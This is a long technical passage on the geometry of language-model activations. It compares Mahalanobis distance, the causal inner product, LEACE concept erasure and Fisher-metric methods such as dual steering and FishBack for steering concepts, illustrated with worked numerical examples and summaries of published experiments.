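Suppose the activations have covariance diag(100, 0.01), so the standard deviations are 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. A one-unit shift then has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. If the logit difference between "yes" and "no" equals the first coordinate, the first shift raises a 50% prediction of "yes" to 73%, and the second has no effect. If the logit difference equals the second coordinate instead, the effects swap and the distances stay the same.

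Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a step is, which may differ from how much it matters. In Lee and Heimersheim's work on GPT-2, small errors did less damage in the directions that Mahalanobis distance weights most, which suggests that the more unusual small errors matter less. One might have expected the opposite, because training never prepared the model for unusual states. The work covered only one small model, and large pushes away from the data may behave differently.

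Keeping a steering step from being unusual is still a reasonable goal. Among all steps that raise a probe's reading w·h by a given amount, the one with the smallest Mahalanobis length points along Σw. Linear discriminant analysis, a common way to fit a probe, sets w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept and Σ is the covariance within each group. Then Σw equals μ₁ − μ₀, the difference of means, which is the usual steering vector. Steering along it is therefore the least unusual way to move this probe by a given amount. This partly justifies the method, but doesn't show whether it limits off-target distortion.

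### When the covariance is wrong

Inverting Σ gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance, and these are the hardest to estimate. With 4,096 or fewer activations in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated covariance has no inverse. With more activations, the smallest estimated variances are still too low. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and we estimate Σ from 8,192 independent activations, the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory. A step in the direction with the lowest estimated variance then appears 3.4 times as long as it is. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so the effective sample size can be smaller than the token count.

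Replacing the inverse with a pseudoinverse avoids the division by zero, but it gives zero weight to any direction in which the reference data never vary. A detector built this way would ignore movement in those directions, even though any such movement would be new.

The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity:

$$\Sigma_\rho = (1 - \rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho \, \tau I$$

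Here τ is the average variance and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. For the covariance diag(100, 0.01), τ is about 50, and a ρ of only 0.01 cuts the score of the second shift from 10 to 1.4 while barely changing the first. Shrinkage moves the distance toward the Euclidean one, and because the identity matrix singles out particular coordinates, the distance is no longer invariant under general linear maps. Shrinkage can also work very badly when one or two directions hold most of the variance, as in some language models, because those directions inflate τ and even a small ρ then adds far more variance to the other directions than they really have. Shrinking toward the diagonal of the estimated covariance is safer if the high-variance directions line up with coordinates.

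A single Gaussian can be the wrong shape for the activations, however much data it is fitted to. Suppose activations on English text cluster around −10 along some direction and activations on code around +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 10. An activation at 0 gets the lowest possible score, although it is ten standard deviations from both clusters. Measuring the distance to the nearest cluster mean fixes this example but requires knowing the clusters.

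### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use a different covariance. They compute it from the unembedding vectors $w_y$, one for each token y in the vocabulary, and not from activations. For two directions u and v in the space of unembedding vectors, their *causal inner product* is

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \, \text{Cov}(w)^{-1} \, v$$

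The covariance gives every token equal weight, however rare the token is in text. It has no sampling error, because it is computed from the whole vocabulary.

The next-token probabilities don't determine an inner product. Replacing every $w_y$ with $Aw_y$ and every final activation $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the angles between vectors, so choosing an inner product requires a further principle. "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes that concepts should be orthogonal if they can vary independently, and calls such concepts *causally separable*. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female with English or French. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't make both changes at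 once.

Suppose the unembedding vectors of these four words are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The gender direction is then (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), with an ordinary cosine of 0.71. The covariance and its inverse are

$$\text{Cov}(w) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Cov}(w)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the causal inner product of the two directions is 0. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" acts as a probe on λ, because its product with λ is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Adding this probe to λ directly raises the logit of "queen" over "king" by 1, but also that of "roi" over "king". Multiplying it by Cov(w)⁻¹ first gives a step along (1, −1), which raises "queen" over "king" by the same amount and leaves "roi" level with "king".

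For activations, the matrix is Cov(w) itself, not its inverse. A step δ in λ has length $\sqrt{\delta^\top \text{Cov}(w)\,\delta}$, the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes that δ causes. So this distance measures an effect on the output, unlike Mahalanobis distance between activations. But it gives tokens with no chance of appearing the same weight as likely ones.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. Each concept must correspond to pairs of single tokens whose differences point roughly the same way, which excludes concepts such as truthfulness. Separable concepts must be uncorrelated for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. There must also be enough mutually separable concepts to span the whole space, which takes 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B. Even then, orthogonality leaves one number per dimension undetermined. Park, Choe and Veitch set all of these numbers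 to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

### Does it separate concepts in real models?

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, gender, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, though the values were larger among related concepts.

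Unexpectedly, most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product. The causal inner product did better on some concepts, such as the contrast between common and rare words. Gemma-2B provides better evidence that the choice of inner product matters, because there the Euclidean version failed to reflect meaning while the causal version still worked. The LLaMA-2 result may have a general explanation. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal in the Euclidean sense, even though the probabilities don't require it.

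A steering experiment used 15 prompts for which "king" was the most likely next word. Adding the gender step raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but not the log-odds of "King" against "king". This result is less informative than it seems, because these log-odds are linear in λ at the last layer. The shift is therefore the same for every prompt, and we can calculate it from the unembedding matrix without running the model.

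*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 blog post, questions whether near-orthogonality shows anything. It repeated the whitening analysis with categories that shouldn't produce it. Words for joy showed no tendency to point away from sadness, and categories made of random objects such as toasters and penguins also looked orthogonal, as did concepts in an untrained, random unembedding matrix. According to the post, whitening pushes token vectors apart, which adds to the near-orthogonality expected in high dimensions. The post mainly criticizes a follow-up paper on hierarchies of concepts, but the objection applies equally to the original plots. Values near zero are expected by default, so the informative values are those that differ from zero.

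In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied 28 contrasts between eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Most contrasts without a language in common were nearly orthogonal, but they acknowledge that whitening alone can produce this. They therefore rely on the exceptions, where the overlap followed known relationships between languages. Some of this overlap may reflect spelling conventions. For example, contrasts involving German overlapped with the direction for capitalisation, and German capitalises its nouns. Steering along the contrasts shifted the log-odds of target words in the expected direction but gave only limited control over generated text.

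Another test suggests that the choice of metric hardly matters in LLaMA-2, though the evidence is indirect. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, built directions for truthfulness and utility from differences between activations, once with Euclidean lengths and once with lengths based on Cov(w). The two versions were nearly the same. But the method uses length only to weight each example in a sum and never applies the metric to the direction itself, so the versions would agree even under very different metrics if the examples had similar relative lengths. The paper's plot of the unembedding matrix's singular values is more direct evidence. The values cluster in a narrow range, so Cov(w) is not far from a multiple of the identity. However, the plot leaves out the top and bottom 1% of values, which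 correspond to the directions where reweighting would matter most.

### Stable logit differences, unstable probabilities

The causal inner product is meant to keep off-target logit differences fixed. In their 2026 paper on softmax geometry, Park and colleagues (including all three original authors) object that this doesn't keep probabilities fixed, because a token's probability depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary, even those outside the relevant pairs.

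Suppose a model gives "king" a probability of 40%, and "King", "queen" and "the" 20% each. A step raises the logit of "queen" by 1 and the logit of "the" by 3, and doesn't change the logits of "king" and "King". The probability of "the" rises to 77.8%, and that of "queen" falls to 10.5%. Judged by logit differences within pairs, the step is still a success, because "queen" has become more likely relative to "king", and "King" is still half as likely as "king".

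The method doesn't guarantee that this failure is avoided, but the failure needn't happen every time. In the 2023 paper's example, "Long live the", the strongest gender step left "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women" as the five most likely next words, so the probability stayed where it should. No single matrix can provide the guarantee at every activation, however, because the effect of a logit change depends on the current prediction. One alternative is to weight tokens by their current probabilities when computing the covariance.

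### A problem in which the norm drops out

*Concept erasure* means editing activations so that linear probes can no longer recover some label Z, such as a word's part of speech, while changing the activations as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) proves that one precise version of this problem can be solved without choosing a norm to measure the change.

The paper first shows that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the activation X and the label. Now let X and Z have mean zero and finite variance. Among all matrices P for which PX has zero covariance with Z, the theorem gives one that minimises the average squared change

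$$\mathbb{E}\left[(PX - X)^\top M \, (PX - X)\right]$$

for every positive semidefinite matrix M at once. The solution is

$$P^* = I - W^+ Q \, W, \qquad W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^+$$

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that correlate with the label. In other words, one whitens the activations, removes those directions and undoes the whitening. A companion theorem adds a constant shift for data whose mean isn't zero.

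The solution doesn't depend on M because the problem splits into independent parts. In coordinates that make M diagonal, the objective is a weighted sum of the squared changes to each coordinate, and the constraint requires each row of P to produce a number uncorrelated with Z. Each row therefore has its own minimisation problem, and a positive weight doesn't change its solution. The solution is also the same in any coordinates, because for any linear reading u·X, the reading u·P*X is the closest one, in mean squared error, that is uncorrelated with Z.

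Steering can't be solved one coordinate at a time, because its single constraint, that w·δ equal some target, involves all the coordinates of δ. A large change in one coordinate can substitute for a small change in another, so the solution M⁻¹w depends on how heavily M weights changes in each.

In an example from the paper, X₁ and the label Z are independent and each equals −1 or +1 with equal probability, while X₂ = X₁ + Z. Setting X₂ to zero erases the label with an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, which removes only Z and gives an average squared change of 1. If M weights squared changes to the second coordinate 100 times as heavily, the averages become 200 and 100, and LEACE's is still smaller.

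The theorem requires M to be the same at every activation, because a metric that varies from point to point, as output-based metrics generally do, wouldn't factor out. The guarantee also concerns average loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that classes with equal means can still differ in how a linear score ranks them. For example, if one class always scores 0 and the other scores −1 90% of the time and +9 the rest, both means are 0, but the first class ranks higher in 90% of comparisons.

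An edit can do a lot of damage even if it is the smallest possible in every fixed norm. When *LEACE* erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal projection that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. Some of the increase is presumably intended, since a model that can't use parts of speech should predict worse. But in Pythia 12B the loss reached 3.20, above the 2.66 from guessing by token frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information can't explain a loss above that baseline, so the edit must have disrupted something else.

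## The Fisher metric at the output layer

At the final layer, we can derive the *Fisher metric* from the model's predictions, without any reference data. Under this metric, the squared length of a small step is twice the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the step. For a softmax output, the metric's matrix is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability.

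### From KL divergence to a covariance matrix

The derivation, which Wang and colleagues set out in full, starts by writing the softmax formula as a single exponential:

$$p_\lambda(y) = \exp\big(w_y \cdot \lambda - A(\lambda)\big), \qquad A(\lambda) = \ln \sum_{y} \exp(w_y \cdot \lambda)$$

A is the *log-normaliser*, the amount one must subtract from every logit to make the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a step δ moves λ to λ + δ. The log-ratio of a token's old probability to its new one is then A(λ + δ) − A(λ) − $w_y$·δ. The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio under the old probabilities:

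$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\lambda \,\|\, p_{\lambda+\delta}) = A(\lambda + \delta) - A(\lambda) - \phi(\lambda) \cdot \delta, \qquad \phi(\lambda) = \sum_y p_\lambda(y) \, w_y$$

The vector φ is the average unembedding vector under the current prediction. It is also the gradient of A, because differentiating the logarithm of the sum weights each $w_y$ by its token's share of the sum, which is the token's probability. So A(λ) + φ(λ)·δ is the height at λ + δ of the plane that touches A at λ, and the KL divergence is the gap between A and that plane at λ + δ. For any convex function, such a gap is called a *Bregman divergence*. *Statistical exponential families* (2009) gives the same identity for the whole exponential family, a large class of distributions that includes Gaussians.

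For a small step, the gap depends on how sharply A curves. Each probability changes at the rate p(y)($w_y$ − φ), so the matrix of second derivatives of A is

$$H = \sum_y p(y)\,(w_y - \phi)\, w_y^\top = \sum_y p(y)\,(w_y - \phi)(w_y - \phi)^\top$$

The two sums are equal because the deviations $w_y$ − φ average to zero. H is therefore the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction. Expanding A to second order gives

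$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\lambda \,\|\, p_{\lambda+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \, \delta^\top H \, \delta$$

with an error that shrinks as the cube of the step's length.

The quantity δᵀHδ is the variance of the logit changes $w_y$·δ, with each token weighted by its probability, so it is zero for a step that raises all logits equally. To second order, the KL divergence is the same in both directions and the squared Hellinger distance is δᵀHδ/8, so the choice between these measures matters only for larger steps.

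The Fisher metric also passes Yao and colleagues' symmetry test. When a change of coordinates turns every $w_y$ into $Bw_y$ without changing the probabilities, H becomes BHBᵀ, and every step keeps its Fisher length. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) cites a stronger result, Chentsov's theorem. The Fisher metric is, up to an overall scale, the only metric on probability distributions that doesn't change under transformations that preserve statistical information.

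### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary is "tea", "coffee" and "water", with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average vector φ is (0.6, 0.3), and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.18 \\ 0.18 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & -0.18 \\ -0.18 & 0.21 \end{pmatrix}$$

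The steps (0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) have the same Euclidean length. For (0.1, −0.1), δᵀHδ is 0.0081, so the predicted KL divergence is half that, 0.00405. For (0.1, 0.1), the prediction is 0.00045, nine times smaller. The exact divergences are 0.00397 and 0.00044. Moving along (1, −1) shifts probability between tea and coffee, the two most likely tokens, while moving along (1, 1) shifts probability to both from water, which has only 10%. The approximation gets worse for longer steps. For the step (1, −1), it predicts 0.41, but the exact value is 0.31.

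The probe β = (1, 0) reads the log-odds of tea against water. To raise a probe's reading by ρ at the lowest predicted cost, we minimise ½δᵀHδ subject to β·δ = ρ, which gives

$$\delta = \frac{\rho}{\beta^\top H^{-1} \beta} \, H^{-1} \beta, \qquad \text{at a cost of } \frac{\rho^2}{2\,\beta^\top H^{-1} \beta}$$

Here H⁻¹β points along (7, 6). Raising the reading by 1 costs 0.043 along that direction and 0.12 along the probe itself, 2.8 times as much, even though the step along the probe is shorter. The exact results for steps of this size are:

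| | Tea | Coffee | Water | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Step along the probe, (1, 0) | 80.3% | 14.8% | 4.9% | 0.109 |
| Step along (7, 6) | 66.9% | 29.0% | 4.1% | 0.034 |

Both steps raise the odds of tea against water from 6 to 16.3. The step along the probe also halves the probability of coffee, which has nothing to do with the reading.

The reduction in δᵀHδ depends on the probe. For (1, −1), which compares tea with coffee, δᵀHδ is only about 1% larger along the raw direction than along the best direction, for the same change in the probe's value. Wang and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two can't exceed (a + b)²/4ab, where a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H, which are the smallest and largest values of δᵀHδ for a step of length 1. The limit in this example is 2.81, so (1, 0) is close to the worst case.

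### Primal and dual coordinates

The average unembedding vector φ can identify a prediction, just as λ does. Park and colleagues call λ the *primal* coordinates of a prediction and φ its *dual* coordinates. Each determines the other, provided every non-zero step changes some probability. In the three-token model, φ = (0.6, 0.3) gives the probabilities of tea and coffee, and λ = (1.79, 1.10) gives their log-odds relative to water.

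A straight line in one set of coordinates is usually curved in the other, so there are two natural ways to interpolate between predictions. If the three tokens are now "Paris", "Berlin" and "the", one context might give them probabilities of 69%, 1% and 30%, while another swaps the figures for the two cities. Averaging the primal coordinates is equivalent to multiplying the two distributions token by token, taking square roots and rescaling to sum to 1, which gives each city 18% and "the" 64%. Averaging the dual coordinates gives each city 35% and "the" 30%.

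The primal midpoint therefore resembles an intersection and the dual midpoint a mixture. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the KL divergence. The primal path minimises a weighted sum of divergences from the interpolated prediction to the two endpoints, which penalises giving probability to a token that is unlikely at either endpoint. The dual path minimises a weighted sum of divergences from the endpoints to the interpolated prediction, which penalises giving low probability to a token that is likely at either endpoint. They call the paths e-geodesics and m-geodesics, although neither is a shortest path under the Fisher metric. The letters stand for exponential and mixture, the terms that *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) uses for the two kinds of interpolation.

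The same pattern appears in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. A caption's embedding serves as λ, and the embeddings of candidate images serve as the unembedding vectors. An image of a black-and-white dog was much more probable at the primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either caption's embedding.

Park and colleagues describe dual interpolation as a linear mixture of the two distributions. This is exact in the three-token example but not in general, because a softmax model can't produce every distribution. Yang, Dai and Salakhutdinov (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, argued that this limits how well such models can fit natural language. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". If their vectors form a parallelogram, with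 king − man = queen − woman, then p(king)·p(woman) = p(queen)·p(man) in every prediction, so the model can't divide its probability between "king" and "woman" alone. If these four words are the whole vocabulary, the dual midpoint between a near-certain "king" and an equally certain "woman" gives each word 25%.

### Dual steering

Euclidean steering with a probe adds β to λ. *Dual steering*, the method that Park and colleagues propose, adds it to φ instead:

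$$\phi(\lambda_t) = \phi(\lambda_0) + t\beta$$

Dual steering avoids the type mismatch between probes and displacements, because φ is an average of unembedding vectors, which act on λ as probes do. In the tea example, dual steering with the probe (1, 0) moves probability from water to tea and leaves coffee at exactly 30%. When the probe's reading has risen by 1, the prediction is 66% tea, 30% coffee and 4% water.

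The activations with a given reading, β·λ = c, form a hyperplane. Park and colleagues prove that the dual path is optimal, in that if an activation $\hat\lambda$ on this hyperplane has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction, it lies on the dual path. By the Bregman formula, minimising the divergence over the hyperplane means minimising A(λ) − φ(λ₀)·λ. At the minimum, the gradient φ($\hat\lambda$) − φ(λ₀) must be perpendicular to the hyperplane and hence parallel to β. The proof assumes that a minimum exists but assumes nothing about concepts.

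Showing that the same point also minimises off-target change requires two more assumptions. The first is that the probe gives the concept's probability at every activation, through P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b), where W is the concept and σ is the logistic function. Every point on the hyperplane then has the same concept probability. The second is that predictions are *concept-factorisable*, meaning that the concept varies independently of everything else.

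Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" 50%, "mother" 10%, "uncle" 25%, "aunt" 5% and "friend" 10%. The male word is five times as likely as the female one in both pairs, so the prediction factorises into a concept distribution, 5/6 male and 1/6 female, and an off-target distribution, 60% parent, 30% parent's sibling and 10% friend. An ideal intervention on gender could raise "mother" to 50% and "aunt" to 25%, and lower "father" to 10% and "uncle" to 5%, leaving "friend" at 10%.

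For factorisable predictions, the KL divergence splits into two terms:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = m_0 \, D_{\text{KL}}(P_0^W \,\|\, P^W) + D_{\text{KL}}(P_0^Z \,\|\, P^Z)$$

Here $P^W$ is the concept distribution, $P^Z$ is the off-target distribution, the subscript 0 marks values before steering, and $m_0$ is the combined probability of all the pairs. The concept term is the same everywhere on the hyperplane, so minimising the total also minimises the off-target term. The result is the smallest off-target change that the unembedding vectors allow, which may not be zero.

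Euclidean steering, which adds a vector v to λ, solves a mirror-image problem. It minimises the KL divergence from the new prediction to the old one, among all predictions with a given value of v·φ. When this divergence is split, the concept term is multiplied by the pairs' combined probability *after* steering, so moving probability out of the pairs reduces that term. Park and colleagues offer this as the reason Euclidean steering shifts probability to unrelated tokens.

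### The regularised algorithm

As an average of unembedding vectors, φ must stay inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. This limits how large a multiple of β can be added to φ before solving for λ. In the tea example the hull is a triangle, and t must stay below 0.1, because tea can't gain more than the 10 percentage points that water has. Park and colleagues therefore follow the dual path in small steps. A small step δ in λ changes φ by about Hδ, so each step should satisfy Hδ = εβ for some small ε. The step's direction is H⁻¹β, which has the smallest Fisher length for a given change along β and is recomputed at each new activation.

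H often has no usable inverse. If "father" and "uncle" have almost all the probability, H records only the variation between those two words, and no step in λ moves φ in the direction from "father" to "mother". The algorithm therefore adds a small multiple of the identity and solves

$$(H + \alpha I)\, v = \beta$$

It then moves λ a fixed distance along v and repeats. When H already covers the direction β, the extra term has little effect. Otherwise, the early steps spread probability over more tokens until there is enough variation along β. Consistent with this, the cosine between β and the actual change in φ rose over the first few steps. It fell later, as φ approached another edge of the convex hull.

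Computing H over Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens at every step would be slow. Park and colleagues used only the 20,000 most likely tokens, which changed H very little. They solved the equation with 20 iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which does not require the full matrix.

### Tests on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B from base verbs toward their third-person, "-ing" and past-tense forms, and from English words toward French ones. They used more than 300 token pairs and took contexts from C4, a collection of web text. They kept only positions where the three most likely tokens were all on the same side of the concept and together had at least 70% of the probability. For MetaCLIP-2, the concepts included blue to red in synthetic images of shapes, and dog to cat and carrot to broccoli in photographs.

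They used two probes for each concept. The *primal mean difference* is the average λ for target contexts minus the average λ for base contexts, and the *dual mean difference* does the same with φ. Both probes separated held-out target and base contexts well. They steered each test context along each probe with both methods until the concept probability reached 0.9999.

Three measures of robustness tracked what else changed during steering. The first is the combined probability of the pairs, which should stay constant. The second is the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering, which should stay low. The third is a measure of rank change, which should also stay low. It adds up how much 1/rank changes for each off-target item, weighted by the item's original probability, and can catch a reordering of the likely alternatives that barely affects the KL divergence.

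Both methods reached the target concept, and dual steering generally did better on all three measures. When a sentence about costs to US taxpayers broke off after "to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering temporarily moved much of it to unrelated tokens such as "to". When Euclidean steering moved the caption "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog, the top result partway through was a picture of a cat and a dog together.

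The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of effect sizes. Dual steering also minimises a quantity close to the off-target KL divergence, so part of its advantage on that measure follows from its design. Its advantages in rank and in the pairs' combined probability are somewhat more informative.

Euclidean steering sometimes did about as well. According to Park and colleagues, this happens when the pairs' combined probability stays roughly constant, because minimising the mirror-image divergence then also minimises its off-target term. The combined probability can stay constant if, for example, the pairs start with nearly all the probability and the steering direction raises their logits more than those of neutral tokens. The primal mean difference often met this condition. Euclidean steering along it kept the off-target KL divergence low for several concepts, though the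 ranking of alternatives could still change considerably.

This exception matters in practice because the usual steering vector is also a difference of mean activations and involves no type mismatch. Euclidean steering looks worst with probes that people less often add directly to activations. A better metric may also help least at the final layer, because Picozzi found that the advantage of Fisher-based steps over Euclidean ones was largest for interventions at early and middle layers and shrank toward the output.

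### Does the probe hold across the hyperplane?

The theorem requires the concept probability to be the same at every activation with the same probe reading, including activations that no text would produce. Park and colleagues tested this by plotting the concept's log-odds against the probe reading. Dual-steered activations typically had a lower concept probability than natural activations with the same reading, so the assumption fails to some extent.

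The tea example suggests one way this can happen. If a probe is flawed, dual steering may change its reading while hardly changing the concept. Suppose the concept is tea versus coffee, for which the correct probe is (1, −1), but training has produced (1, 0). Tea starts with 67% of the pair's combined probability. Raising the reading by 1 along the probe increases this share to 84%, while dual steering increases it to only 69%. Exact dual steering along this probe can never get it past 70%, because coffee's overall probability stays at 30%.

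In the experiments, dual steering with the probes brought the concept probability close to 1. Park and colleagues compared the two methods at equal concept probability, not at equal probe reading, so the mismatch doesn't make the comparison unfair. But because of the mismatch, the optimality theorem can't fully explain the result.

### Do real concepts factorise?

Wang and colleagues prove that a prediction is factorisable exactly when all pairs have the same log-odds. In the family example, (mother − father)·λ must equal (aunt − uncle)·λ, where each word stands for its unembedding vector. The theorem requires this at the starting activation and everywhere on the hyperplane, so all the pairs must have the same difference vector. The dot product of that vector with λ is the concept's log-odds, so the probe must be parallel to the vector. In the theorem's ideal case, one could therefore get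 the probe from the unembedding matrix without training.

The usual account of linear concepts doesn't guarantee equal difference vectors. As Nguyen and Leng note, the definition in the earlier work on the causal inner product requires the differences to point the same way but lets their lengths vary. *All or None* (2024) shows that parallel differences make the log-odds of different pairs proportional, whereas factorisation needs them to be equal. Suppose aunt − uncle is twice as long as mother − father, and both pairs start at even odds. The prediction factorises at first, but stops doing so as soon as steering changes these odds. When "mother" becomes 2.7 times as likely as "father", "aunt" becomes 7.4 times as likely as "uncle".

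Park and colleagues acknowledge that real predictions may not factorise, and point out that the two methods can behave differently even when they don't. The dual path then still minimises the total KL divergence for a given reading, but may not minimise the off-target part.

### When the model is already sure

Language models are often almost certain of the next token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B generate over a million tokens of reasoning about competition mathematics. For 50.6% of the tokens, the entropy of the prediction was below 0.01, so the top token had more than 99.8% of the probability. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that near-certain predictions become more common as the context gets longer.

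H is close to zero at such positions, so the term αI dominates, v approaches β/α, and the regularised algorithm starts out close to Euclidean steering. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 99.8% to tea and 0.1% each to coffee and water. The exact Fisher direction for the probe (1, 0) is almost (1, 1). With α = 0.005, the value that Park and colleagues used, the algorithm instead steps along roughly (6, 1).

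The second-order formula can also be far off for large steps from a confident prediction. In this example, adding (0, 7) to λ raises the probability of coffee from 0.1% to 52%. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.024, but the true value is 0.73. A Fisher length measured only at the start would therefore badly understate the change in the output. Recomputing H along the way avoids this error.

The effect of a fixed α also depends on the units of the activations. Doubling every unembedding vector and halving every λ leaves all predictions unchanged but quadruples H, so the same α has a quarter of its former relative weight. Wang and colleagues avoid this by setting α to the median positive eigenvalue of the metric, which changes with the units. But, as with shrinkage, the result still depends on the choice of coordinates. In Picozzi's tests, the regularised step stayed the same under other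 linear changes of coordinates only if the added matrix was transformed too. Resetting that matrix to the identity changed the step substantially.

Steering generated text usually means intervening at every token, including many where one next token has nearly all the probability and the concept isn't relevant. Park and colleagues tested single predictions at positions they chose because the concept was relevant, so their results don't show how well dual steering works over a whole passage.

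## The Fisher metric at intermediate layers

Steering usually changes an activation h several layers before the output. A small step δ in h moves the final activation λ by about Jδ, and H then gives the KL divergence that this movement causes. Combining the two gives

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J\delta)^\top H\,(J\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

Wang and colleagues call G the *pullback Fisher metric* and build their steering method, FishBack, on it. Like H, G requires no reference data and passes Yao and colleagues' symmetry test. Rewriting every h as Ah turns J into JA⁻¹, so every step keeps its length.

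### The cheapest step

A probe β on λ becomes the covector q = Jᵀβ at the earlier layer, because β·(Jδ) = (Jᵀβ)·δ. To second order, the cheapest step that raises the probe's reading by ρ has the same form as at the final layer, with G in place of H and q in place of β:

$$\delta^* = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^+ q}\, G^+ q, \qquad \text{at a cost of } \frac{\rho^2}{2\, q^\top G^+ q}$$

The formula uses the pseudoinverse G⁺ because G usually has no inverse. It also requires that q have no component in the directions to which G gives zero length, since a step in those directions would otherwise raise the reading without adding any length.

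Suppose that in the tea, coffee and water example the later layers double the first coordinate of h and shrink the second to a tenth, so J = diag(2, 0.1). Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & -0.036 \\ -0.036 & 0.0021 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step of length 1 costs 0.48 along the first axis and 0.00105 along the second, about 457 times less.

The probe for tea against water, β = (1, 0), pulls back to q = (2, 0). A step of (0.5, 0) along q raises the probe's reading by 1, but the step that does so with the least change to the output distribution, as measured by G, is (0.5, 8.57). The changes are 0.12 and 0.043, as they were at the final layer, because J maps these steps to the same two steps in λ. But the second step is now 17 times as long as the first in Euclidean terms. Directions that the later layers shrink add little to the change measured by G, so the step that minimises this change can be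 very long, and the approximation has to hold over that whole length.

For the probe that compares tea with coffee, (1, −1), the metric hardly mattered at the final layer, where a step along the raw direction changed the output distribution only 1% more than the best step did. At the earlier layer, the pulled-back probe is (2, −0.1), and a step along it changes the output distribution 20% more than the best step does.

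### Why the gain depends on the probe

When G has an inverse, the cost of steering along q, divided by the lowest possible cost, is

$$R = \frac{(q^\top G\, q)\,(q^\top G^{-1} q)}{(q \cdot q)^2}$$

If q lies along an eigenvector of G, then R = 1 and correcting the metric gains nothing. If q has components along eigenvectors with both small and large eigenvalues, moving mostly along those with small eigenvalues produces the same change in the reading with a step that is shorter under G.

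In the example, the eigenvalues of G are 0.961 and 0.00075, so the limit (a + b)²/4ab on the ratio is 321. The covector (2, 0) has a ratio of only 2.8, because 99.9% of its squared length lies along the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue. A probe that pulled back to (1, 1) would have a ratio of 320, because its squared length would be split almost equally between the two eigenvectors.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, among steps d with the same effect on the reading, ½dᵀGd exceeds its minimum by ½eᵀGe, where e is the difference between d and the minimizing step. A steering vector can therefore have a low cosine with the best direction and still be nearly as good, if e lies in directions where G is close to zero.

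### FishBack on three language models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small at layers 3, 6, 9 and 11, Llama-3-8B at layers 8, 16 and 24, and Qwen3-8B at layers 6, 18 and 27. The concepts were the three verb forms from Park and colleagues, with 50 contexts per concept for GPT-2 and Llama and 100 for Qwen. Each method had to bring the concept's share of the pairs' probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Wang and colleagues compared off-target KL divergence at the exact point where each method reached a target, counting only cases that both methods completed.

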